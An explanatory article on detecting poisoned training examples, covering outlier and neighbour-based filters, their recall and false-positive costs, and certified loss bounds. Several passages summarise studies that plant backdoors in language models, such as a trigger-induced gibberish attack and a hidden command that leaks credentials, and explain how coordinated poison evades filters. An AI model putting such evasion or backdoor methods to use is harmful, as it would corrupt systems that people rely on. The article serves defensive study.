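# Data sanitization and the detection of poisoned training examples

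## What a poisoning filter does

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Data sanitization is a defence in which the developer looks for these poisoned examples and deletes them before or during training. A sanitization filter scores each example by how suspicious it looks and removes those that score above a threshold.

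Attackers can poison training data because few developers write or collect all of it themselves. Large language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web, and the examples for fine-tuning (a later, shorter round of training) often come from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) discuss both routes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, and add that researchers have studied the contractor route much less. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list decides what later downloaders receive from it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures. Some systems also learn from their users. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*,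 Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, as a real case of poisoning.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides poisoning attacks into three types according to the attacker's aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack causes one chosen mistake, for instance on a single photograph, and leaves the model's other outputs unchanged. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in a picture or a particular phrase.

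A developer who tests the finished model on ordinary data will notice a general loss of accuracy, but targeted and backdoor attacks barely affect accuracy on that data. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that sorts Hindi product reviews by sentiment. The attacker plants positive reviews that contain the Hindi phrase for "I bought last week" and labels them negative. The trained model handles ordinary reviews correctly but gets the sentiment backwards whenever the phrase appears.

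Somebody reading that training set might catch those reviews, because their labels are plainly wrong. The same is true of label flipping, where the attacker changes only the labels. A clean-label poison is harder to spot because its label looks correct to a human and the attacker has changed only the input, often by an amount too small to see.

### The common pipeline

Most filters follow one routine. The defender starts with clean and poisoned examples mixed together, does not know which are which, and then takes these steps:

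1. Fit a detector, meaning some summary of what normal data looks like. The average position of each class is a simple one.
2. Score every example against that summary, for instance by its distance from the average of its class.
3. Set a threshold. It can be a fixed score, or a share of the data that the defender is willing to lose, such as the most suspicious 5%.
4. Remove every example above the threshold.
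5. Train the model on the rest.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) puts the routine into symbols. Let D_c be the clean examples and D_p the poisoned ones. The detector has parameters β, which the defender computes from the whole mixture D_c ∪ D_p. An example with input x and label y receives a score s_β(x, y), and the filter keeps it if the score lies below a threshold τ_y for its class. Everything that would pass forms the feasible set:

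F_β = {(x, y) : s_β(x, y) < τ_y}

The model then trains on (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F_β. The feasible set contains every example that the filter would let through, including examples that nobody has made yet, so it defines which poisoned examples an attacker can add without having them removed. The first step has a weakness, because β comes from the mixture and the poisoned examples therefore help define the standard of normality that the filter uses to judge them.

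Filters differ mainly in the first two steps. They may measure distance in the raw data, the model's loss on each example, activation patterns inside a network, or the estimated effect of one example on the trained model. Some also repeat the cycle during training, dropping examples each time.

### Counting what a filter removed

Suppose a training set has 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 90 of the poisoned examples and 500 of the clean ones.

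| | Clean | Poisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Removed | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| Left for training | 9,500 | 10 | 9,510 |

The poison rate, written ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. In a dataset with 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, ε is 1%. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would delete 90 of the poisoned examples and 500 of the clean ones. About 85% of the deleted examples would be clean, because the dataset has a hundred times as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

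The table does not show the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted. Measuring that rate requires training a model on the remaining 9,510 examples and then testing that model. Researchers can fill in the poisoned column and compute recall because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender outside an experiment cannot.

Papers calculate rates with different denominators, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in networks that compute with timed pulses, states an attack rate of 0.1, but the pool its filters searched held 592 poisoned samples and 3,000 clean ones. The paper divides by the whole pool and gets 0.165, while dividing by the clean samples gives 0.197. In their backdoor attacks, Han and colleagues poisoned 10% of one class, which was 1% of the full training set. They define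 the "false-positive rate" as the share of removed examples that were clean, so the filter in the table would score 85% by their measure rather than 5%.

### Why high recall need not mean a safe model

Filtering cut the poison rate in the example from 1% to about 0.1%. This does not necessarily make an attack much weaker, because experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to implant a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

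The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely by setting. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model to leak a user's credentials through a hidden command. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up nearly half of the data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed far fewer to make a classifier accept malicious prompts. On a model of 1.5 billion parameters, ten poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 1.7%, the same as none, and 25 gave 100%. On a related model of 7 billion parameters, five gave 58%, and the attack had saturated by fifteen. The ten poisoned examples that survive filtering in the table could therefore be harmless on one model and a serious problem on a larger one.

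Neither SilentCall nor Lelle's study tested its attack against a training-data filter. The ten examples that slip past a filter would be the ones it rated most normal, which might make them weaker than ten chosen at random. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned examples that had passed a real filter. Their filter caught 91% of the poisoned examples in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on models that match pictures with text. In a follow-up experiment, they deleted only the poisoned examples that the filter had caught, kept all the clean data, and trained again. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 81% without filtering. When they deleted every poisoned example, success fell to 1.6%. False positives may also do more than waste data, because deleting randomly chosen clean examples, and no poison, raised attack success to 94%. Each figure comes from a single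 training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap between 79% and 1.6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

A filter with low recall can also weaken an attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures, Han and colleagues' filter found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but attack success still dropped from 30% to 10%, or from six successes to two in 20 trials. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples to work.

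Attack success alone is an incomplete measure of a filter, because a defender can always reduce it by throwing away most of the data. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, two filters both reduced attack success to 5%, but one removed about 900 images and the other about 20,000. A fair report on a filter has to give attack success after training, the clean data lost and the accuracy that remains.

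### What the defender may know

Filters also differ in what the defender must know beforehand, and a result that depends on unusual knowledge may not carry over to a real training set. *SCR* (2026) describes a common intermediate case. The defender has the data and controls training, but does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much, with what kind of poison, or which class the poison targets. The defender's only advantage is a small set of examples known to be clean.

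Knowing the poison rate helps a defender set the filter's threshold. If 20% of the data is poisoned, a filter that always deletes the top 5% leaves at least three quarters of the poison, however well it ranks the examples. Li and colleagues tested almost this case, with a stated poison rate of 20%. Removing a fixed 5% left attack success at 97.6%, while a version that chose the amount from the data left it at 4%. A defender who overestimates the poison rate loses clean examples, and if the data contains no poison, every example the filter removes is clean.

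The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs. If the 10,000 clean examples in the table were split equally among ten classes and all the poison carried one label, a defender who knew that label could search 1,100 examples instead of 10,100, and the poison rate there would be 10%. Layek and colleagues note that some well-known filters may need to know the target class or the approximate proportion of poison. Experiments sometimes supply this knowledge without emphasizing it. The pool in *Temporal Poisoning*, for example, contained only samples from the target class.

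A trusted set gives the filter normal data to compare against, provided that the set is clean. The methods that Han and colleagues review need from 100 trusted examples to 20% of the training data. Their review also reports an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples whose labels looked right. In that study, a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made one detector perform worse than random guessing. So a clean trusted set may be the hardest of these assumptions to meet, at least against clean-label poison.

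Filtering is much easier when the defender has already seen a failure, such as a misclassified input or a few poisoned examples found in an investigation. Han and colleagues gave their filter 20 verified clean images from CIFAR-10 and two verified poisoned ones. The filter compares each remaining image with those 22, gives more weight to the most similar, and removes the image if the poisoned ones carry at least half the weight. Against three targeted attacks, it found, on average, at least 480 of 500 poisoned images. It did less well against backdoors, one of which still succeeded 46% of the time.

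*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes two extremes of what a defender might know. The "basic" defender is looking for poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target, while the "oracle" defender knows both exactly. No real defender is likely to know this much, but the oracle setting is useful for negative results, because an attack that gets past the oracle is unlikely to be stopped by a defender who knows less.

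### Why the attacker should know the filter

A filter's recall depends on the attack. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), one established filter caught 93% of the poisoned examples from a simple patch backdoor but 12% of those from a subtler clean-label attack. The clean-label attack was not designed with this filter in mind. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the filter, can be expected to evade it at least as well.

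Many filters are public, and an attacker who has a copy can adjust the poison until it passes. Researchers therefore usually want to test filters against an attacker who knows how they work. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) assumed such an attacker. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) presented a backdoor that hid poisoned inputs from filters that look for them in a network's internal activations.

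Real attackers rarely know the rest of the training set or the exact threshold, so this may be too pessimistic. Cinà and colleagues concede that complete knowledge does not always reflect practical cases, but defend assuming it as a worst-case test. But *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attacker who knows the data and the model but not which defence is in use, and who tries to do damage while staying inconspicuous. This attacker got past existing defences for models that predict numbers, and in some cases the defended model did worse than one with no defence. Keeping the choice of filter secret may therefore protect the defender less than one would hope.

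### Scope and the shared premise

Sanitization in this sense applies to training data. Some language-model systems also fetch documents while answering a question, and an attacker can poison those too. *ShieldRAG* (2026) filters such documents, but they never enter training, so removing one affects only the answer. Screening users' inputs for triggers after deployment is also a separate defence. A developer who downloads a finished model from a stranger has no training set to filter.

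All filters are built on the assumption that poison must differ measurably from clean data to work. A hundred examples that taught the model the same things as the other ten thousand would change nothing. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* examines one version of this assumption, in which an attacker with few examples must make them unusual to have much effect, and a detector can then find them. Li and colleagues argue more carefully that each poisoned example may look ordinary, but that the group must together pull the model hard enough towards the attacker's goal, which may leave traces in the data.

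Poison must influence the model almost by definition, but a filter can detect it only if that influence shows up in the particular quantity the filter measures. Li and colleagues call this an empirical prediction, not a guarantee, and attackers have already made it fail for several outlier filters by coordinating their poisoned examples. The prediction has to be tested separately for each kind of score.

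## Removing points that lie far from the rest

### Early filters for network traffic and spam

Some intrusion detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If their training traffic already contains an attack, they will treat later copies of that attack as normal. In 2007, *Data Sanitization*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, proposed cleaning the traffic before training. A year later, the group's *Casting out Demons* tested a fuller version of the method on 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts.

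They cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, or micro-model, on each. All 100 micro-models then judged every packet in the next 100 hours. Writing Lᵢ(P) = 1 if micro-model i found packet P abnormal and 0 if it did not, the packet's score was the weighted vote

score(P) = (1/W) Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(P)

where wᵢ is the weight of micro-model i and W is the sum of the weights. The filter dropped packets that scored above a threshold V, and the final detector learned from the rest.

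This works if each attack is brief enough to appear in only a few slices. If a share N of the micro-models has learned to treat an attack as normal, the remaining 1 − N can still flag it. With equal weights, the filter removes the attack as long as 1 − N is greater than V.

Without cleaning, the detector Anagram missed every attack packet in the final 100 hours on all three hosts, but with cleaning it caught them all. Cleaning also raised the share of attack packets that a second detector, Payl, caught from 0% to 77% on the first host, from 40% to 61% on the second and from 64% to 87% on the third. But when the researchers planted one attack in every slice, as a persistent attacker might, Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. They suggested that sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, since few attackers could poison many sites at once.

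*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attacker who sends spam containing tens of thousands of common words, so that a filter trained on it learns to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, the SpamBayes filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The "reject on negative impact" defence measures the harm each email does. It trains a filter on a random sample of 20 emails, with and without the email being tested, and compares the errors on 50 others, averaging over five samples. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack email and none of the 120 ordinary ones. However, the defence failed against spam containing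 the words of one particular message that the victim was going to receive, such as a competitor's bid, because the 50 validation emails may not include anything like that future message.

### Four geometric scores

Retraining for every example takes a lot of computation on large datasets. Geometric filters avoid retraining by treating each example as a point x and measuring only where it lies. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* describes four of these filters and a fifth based on the model's loss.

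The centroid filter measures the distance from an example to μ_y, the average (or centroid) of its class:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

Filtering by distance from the class average relies on poison lying far from that average. It also treats all directions alike, which is a problem when there are many features. If clean examples typically differ from the average by 1 on each of 10,000 features, they lie about 100 units away from it. A poisoned example could match the average on 9,999 features, differ by 100 on the last, and lie no farther away than a typical clean example.

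The slab filter counts only position along the line between the two class centroids, on the theory that this is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart:

s(x, y) = |(μ₁ − μ₋₁)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|

It cannot see displacement at right angles to that line, however large.

The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance from an example x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. It relies on poisoned examples being isolated, so it misses those that lie close together.

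The subspace filter, often called the SVD filter after singular value decomposition, assumes that clean data vary mainly in a few directions. It finds those directions, puts them in the columns of a matrix B, and measures how much of x they leave unexplained:

s(x, y) = ‖(I − BBᵀ)x‖

Poisoned points that lie within the subspace get low scores. Poisoned points can also get low scores if they are numerous or extreme enough to determine one of the main directions.

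A small share of poisoned points can hardly move the average of a large, well-clustered class, so the centroid and slab filters are relatively stable. Researchers have computed worst-case bounds on the damage caused by poison that gets past these filters. A few added points can change the other two scores much more.

### One outlier and five copies

For example, one class has nine clean points in a square grid, with each coordinate equal to −1, 0 or 1. A second class is the same grid centred at (0, 10). An attacker adds a point at (6, 0) and labels it as the first class.

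With k = 4, the nearest-neighbour filter scores each point by the distance to its fourth-nearest neighbour. The new point scores 6 and no clean point scores above 2, so a threshold of 3 removes the new point and keeps the rest.

Now the attacker adds five copies of the point instead. Each copy has four others at distance zero, so its score is 0, the lowest in the dataset. A filter with a fixed threshold of 3 removes nothing, and one that always deletes the few highest-scoring points would begin with the clean points at the corners of the grid.

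The table compares the four filters on this example. The subspace filter here uses one direction, fitted to the first class alone.

| Filter | Lone outlier | Highest clean score | Each of five copies | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 4) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Centroid | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Slab | 3.2 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Subspace | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

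The centroid filter still ranks the five copies as most suspicious, but they have moved the class average more than 2 units towards themselves, so a threshold of 3 would now also remove three clean points. In a class of thousands, five copies would barely move the average. The slab filter misses the outlier because the outlier lies to one side of the line between the classes. The subspace filter misses even the lone outlier because that point is extreme enough to determine the main direction of such a small class.

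A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy and still keep the copies close together. The number of copies needed depends only on k, not on the size of the dataset. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* uses k = 5, so a tight group of six is enough.

### Comparing labels with the neighbours' labels

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that label flipping adds no strange artefacts to the inputs. A flipped example may still stand out because its neighbours carry a different label.

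*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a defence that relabels suspicious training examples instead of deleting them. For each example, it finds the k nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least η, the example is given that label too. The defence relies on the attacker flipping labels far from the boundary between the classes, where a flip does the most damage but is also easiest to spot.

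They tested relabelling on three two-class problems: diagnosing breast cancer, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and recognising spam. Each training set had only 100 examples. The attack flipped one label at a time, choosing the flip that most increased the model's loss on separate data. Flipping 20% of all labels (a poison rate ε of 25%) raised the error of a linear classifier by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. With relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and only slightly higher on the digits.

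The researchers set η to 0.5, which with two classes means that every example takes the majority label of its neighbours. They chose k using 100 trusted examples, which is generous given that the training set was the same size. Larger values of k worked better under heavy poisoning, and smaller values worked better when there was little or none. They did not study cases where flipped examples support one another or where the attacker tries to avoid detection, which they left for later work.

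Clean-label poison calls for a different comparison. In a feature collision attack, the attacker might want a model to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker takes pictures of frogs and alters them slightly, so that the network's representation of each lies close to that of the aeroplane. If φ(x) is the representation of x, x_t the target photograph and x_b the original frog, the poisoned picture is the x that minimises

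‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + ‖x − x_b‖²

The first term pulls the picture's representation towards the aeroplane's, while the second keeps the picture looking like a frog. Training on such pictures shifts the model's boundary so that they fall on the frog side, and the aeroplane ends up there too.

In a clean-label attack, poisoned images labelled "frog" can be surrounded by aeroplanes in the space of representations. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that removes every image whose label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in that space. If n poisoned images lie together among aeroplanes, choosing k greater than 2n prevents them from forming a majority in one another's neighbourhoods.

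The researchers crafted 16 sets of 50 poisoned images to test the defense against feature collision on CIFAR-10. Deep k-NN, with k = 5,000, removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A centroid filter on the same representations removed 395 of the poisoned images. The researchers also tried convex polytope attacks, which surround the target with poisoned images instead of placing them all on top of it. For each attack, they fine-tuned a model on 500 images, five of them poisoned. Over 102 such sets, Deep k-NN with k = 50 removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. The centroid filter removed all but one of the poisoned images, but also 9.1% of the clean ones. No attack succeeded after Deep k-NN filtering.

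### Later tests of Deep k-NN

Peri and colleagues called their filter a simple baseline and warned that it might do worse if poisoned images did not cluster in this way. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a stronger version of the polytope attack, points out that the attacker can respond by adding more poisoned images near the first ones until enough of them remain after the vote.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) tested the filter with much more poison, 14% of a fine-tuning set that had 50 images per class. Among attacks that worked without a defence, Deep k-NN reduced the success rate of feature collision to 8%. But Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 66% of the time, and gradient matching, which imitates the training updates the attacker wants, 48%. The amount of poison probably explains part of this. Of the 500 images, 70 were poison, so a neighbourhood large enough to include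 all the poison and all 50 clean images of the target's class would vote for the poison's label.

The same paper proposes a more robust filter. It summarises each image's activations at many layers of the network, compares them with the average for every class, and removes the image if it is closest to a class other than its own. This reduced the success rate of both stronger attacks to about 4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The filter may work better because it checks whether an image resembles another class, which a targeted attack requires, and not just whether it is unusual for its own.

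Han and colleagues retested Deep k-NN in 2026 on all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. The filter found only 19 to 219 of the poisoned images on average, depending on the attack, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean. Even so, attacks that succeeded up to 100% of the time without a defence succeeded at most 20% of the time with the filter.

In one setting, gradient matching went from 19 successes in 20 trials to two after the filter removed 39 of the 500 poisoned images. The filter may not be responsible for the whole improvement. Test accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, far more than losing 225 of 50,000 images should cause, so some other difference in training may have weakened both the attack and the model. It is also possible that those 39 images were responsible for most of the attack's effect.

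### The cost to rare but honest data

A distance filter removes the most unusual examples, whether or not anyone tampered with them. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones, and the filter deletes the most distant 5%, or about 52 examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* uses roughly these settings. The filter would delete the 22 most unusual clean examples if it caught all the poisoned ones, and the 52 most unusual if it caught none.

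The nearest-neighbour filter is especially likely to remove small groups. With k = 4, it keeps a cluster of five similar examples but removes a cluster of four if it is far enough from everything else. An attacker can avoid removal by adding a fifth copy, but a speaker of a rare dialect or a patient with a rare disease can't do the same.

Cretu and colleagues deliberately removed rare honest traffic, such as the random parts of web cookies, because they did not consider it useful for describing normal behaviour. Cleaning increased false alarms in five of their six combinations of detector and host. In the worst case for the Anagram detector, the rate rose from 0.01% to 0.34% of packets, or from about 66 false alarms to over 2,200 in 100 hours. A likely reason is that the detector no longer recognised honest traffic that the filter had removed from its training data.

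How much accuracy falls depends on how many similar examples remain. EPIC, a filter that drops examples whose effect on training is unlike that of any others, stopped every attack in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, but accuracy fell from 89% to around 70% at its milder settings. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned on the full CIFAR-10 set, EPIC removed over 9,000 images with no noticeable loss of accuracy. However, a small subgroup could lose most of its examples without changing average accuracy much. Few studies directly count how many deleted examples come from such subgroups.

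Some evidence suggests that filtering works less well when some classes have fewer examples than others. Han and colleagues' own filter removed about 200 clean images when its trusted examples covered all classes equally, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they did not. Peri and colleagues found that Deep k-NN became less reliable once the target's class had fewer than 70% as many examples as the others, because there were too few clean neighbours to outvote the poisoned ones. Accuracy also began to fall when k exceeded twice the class size, because clean examples then had too many neighbours from other classes.

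They duplicated examples from small classes until all classes were the same size. This made the defence almost perfect again and improved accuracy by up to 8%, although some of that gain may come from training more often on the rare class. The copies protect clean examples in the same way that copies had protected the attacker's outlier. But if the poisoned examples carry the label of a small class, the procedure duplicates them too.

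## Upper bounds on the damage that passes an outlier filter

A filter that stops every attack in an experiment may still fail against an untried one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) considered a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a simple classifier. They computed an approximate upper limit, called a certificate, on that classifier's loss, whatever poisoned examples the attacker adds. The same calculation produces an attack, which helps to show whether the limit is much too high.

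### The game and the hinge loss

The attacker and the defender act in a fixed order:

1. The defender collects n clean examples from the same source as the data that the model will later face.
2. The attacker, who has seen these examples and knows the defender's method, adds εn poisoned ones.
3. The defender discards everything outside the feasible set F and trains a model θ on the rest.
4. The defender's penalty is the model's average loss on new, clean data, known as the test loss.

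The attack is indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker wants to make the test loss as high as possible. The attacker can add examples but not change existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that anyone with an account can submit a product review, while altering stored data requires breaking into the system.

Their classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score ⟨θ, x⟩, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an example with label y, the hinge loss is

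ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

The hinge loss is zero if the score is on the correct side and at least 1 away from zero. It rises in a straight line as the score moves the wrong way, and reaches 1 at the boundary between the classes. Every misclassified example therefore has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate. A defender who shows that the average loss is at most 0.07 has also shown that the error rate is at most 7%. A linear classifier trained with this loss is called a support vector machine (SVM).

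### From the test loss to U(θ)

The defender would like to know the highest test loss that any poisoned set could cause. Computing this directly is usually intractable, because the effect of each possible set depends on the model that training on it would produce. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with something easier in five steps:

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the n clean training examples. The two should be close if n is large and the model cannot overfit much. This is an approximation.
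2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter, still dividing the total by n. Hinge loss is never negative, so this can only raise the figure.
3. Assume that the defender keeps all the clean examples. The trained model is then the one with the lowest total loss on exactly the examples in the sum. This is also an approximation.
4. Take the worst case over all poisoned sets D_p inside the feasible set. With D_c for the clean examples, this gives the min-max value

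   M = max over D_p ⊆ F of [ min over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) ], summing over D_c ∪ D_p

5. Reverse the order, so that the defender chooses θ first and the attacker responds. The attacker now has more information, so the loss is at least as high as before.

Reversing the order makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Once θ is fixed, the attacker can do no better than put all εn poisoned examples at the single point in F where that model's loss is highest. This gives

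M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over D_c + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

U(θ) is the clean loss plus ε times the largest loss in the feasible set. It is an upper bound on M for every θ, so a defender who ends the search for the best θ early still has a valid but looser bound. The bound is low if some model fits the clean data well and has a small loss everywhere in the feasible set. A stricter filter shrinks the feasible set, which can lower the second term.

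*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* states the same bound with an extra factor of 1 + ε, because it averages the loss over clean and poisoned examples together.

### A worked example on a line

Suppose half of the clean examples lie at x = 2 with label +1, and the other half at x = −2 with label −1. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and its score for an input x is θx. Every clean example has loss max(0, 1 − 2θ), which is zero once θ reaches 1/2.

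The filter keeps examples within a distance r of their class mean, which is 2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class. The worst positive example it lets through lies at x = 2 − r. The worst negative example lies at x = −2 + r and has the same loss.

With r = 1, the worst positive example is at x = 1, so

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + ε(1 − θ)

At θ = 1 both terms are zero. The bound is 0, however much poison the attacker adds.

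With r = 4, the attacker can put a positive label at x = −2, right on top of the negative class. The loss there is 1 + 2θ, so

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + ε(1 + 2θ)

When ε < 1, raising θ towards 1/2 reduces the clean loss faster than it increases the poison term. Beyond 1/2, the clean loss is zero and only the poison term grows. The minimum is therefore at θ = 1/2, where the bound is 2ε.

An attacker can reach this value by putting all εn poisoned examples at x = −2 with label +1. The model with the lowest total loss is then θ = 1/2, and that loss is exactly 2ε. This model still classifies every clean example correctly with zero loss, so the whole 2ε comes from the poisoned examples, whose loss the derivation added in its second step. The bound can therefore be well above the real damage when the model does not fit the poisoned examples.

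A wider filter does allow real damage, as this table for ε = 30% shows.

| r | Worst positive example allowed | Best θ | Bound | Loss on clean data after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | x = −2 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | x = −4 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | x = −8 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |

With r = 10, the poison lies so far out that any positive θ adds more loss on the poisoned examples than it removes on the clean ones. The best model is θ = 0, which gives every input the same score and no longer separates the classes. This happens once r exceeds 2 + 2/ε, which is about 8.7 at a poison rate of 30% and nearly 69 at 3%. An attacker with little poison needs a very loose filter to do any damage here, partly because the two classes are so cleanly separated.

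### Computing the bound and an attack together

With thousands of features, finding the best θ takes an algorithm. Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning, in which a model changes a little after each new example. They start from θ = 0 and run εn rounds, one for each poisoned example. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the example in F with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Use it to calculate U(θ), and record the result as U* if it is the lowest so far.
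3. Add the example to the attack.
4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that example, while keeping the weights below a set size.

At the end, the defender has an upper bound, U*, and a complete set of εn poisoned examples. The loss of a model trained on the clean data plus this set is a lower bound on M, because M is the loss under the best possible attack. M therefore lies between that loss and U*.

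The distance between them depends on the algorithm's regret. Regret is the total loss of the changing models over all the rounds, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same examples. Dividing by the number of rounds turns the first total into the average of U(θ), which is at least U*. It turns the second total into the loss of the best model on the clean data plus all the collected examples, which is exactly the loss that the attack causes. Therefore

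U* − (loss under the attack) ≤ Regret(εn) / εn

Hinge loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For convex losses, some online algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With a suitable step size, this algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed maximum gap between the upper bound and the damage the attack does. On large datasets, the two are nearly equal.

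In the worked example with r = 4, the algorithm raises θ to about 1/2 and then keeps it near that value. After the first round or so, it always picks a positive example at x = −2 or its mirror image. Training on these examples gives a loss of 2ε, the same as the bound.

### Results when poison cannot move the filter

In their first experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues kept only examples that passed both the centroid filter, which the paper calls the sphere defence, and the slab filter. They calculated the class centroids from clean data, so poison could not affect the feasible set. A real defender could not build this fixed filter without already knowing the clean data, but an attack that gets past it should worry defenders who have to estimate the centroids.

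The experiments used MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For Dogfish, the SVM learned from 2,048 features that an existing neural network had extracted from each photograph. At a poison rate of 30%, the certified limit on the error rate was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The highest test error in the attacks actually run was 4%.

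The algorithm's attack was stronger than one that flipped labels and one that adjusted the poison step by step to increase the test loss. On MNIST-1-7, it put most of the poison close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set. The training loss it caused was close to the upper bound for both datasets, so a better search would not have lowered that bound much.

The filter did much less to protect a classifier of film reviews. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews with 89,527 distinct words, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many words that have little to do with whether a review is positive. Each such word gives the attacker another direction in which to move an example without helping to separate the classes.

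The worst case for IMDB could be higher than 23%. A poisoned review must contain each word a whole number of times, so the researchers had to round the word counts in the attack their algorithm found, which may have weakened it. They ignored this restriction when calculating the upper bound, which can make it too high. The gap between the bound and the attack remained large on both IMDB and Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary email.

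The good results on MNIST-1-7 may be due more to the data than to the filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked SVMs trained without a filter. With 3% poison, the best of four kinds of attack raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, compared with 7.9 on Dogfish and 31.9 on Enron.

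To explain the differences, they derived a simpler bound. It is the clean loss of the model that fits the clean data best, plus ε times the loss for an error as large as the full width of the feasible set. The width is measured along the direction the model uses to tell the classes apart. A dataset should therefore be hard to poison if its classes lie far apart compared with their own spread and with the width of the feasible set. On MNIST-1-7, the distance between the classes was 6.25 times their spread and 0.23 times the width. On Enron, the figures were 1.18 and 0.01.

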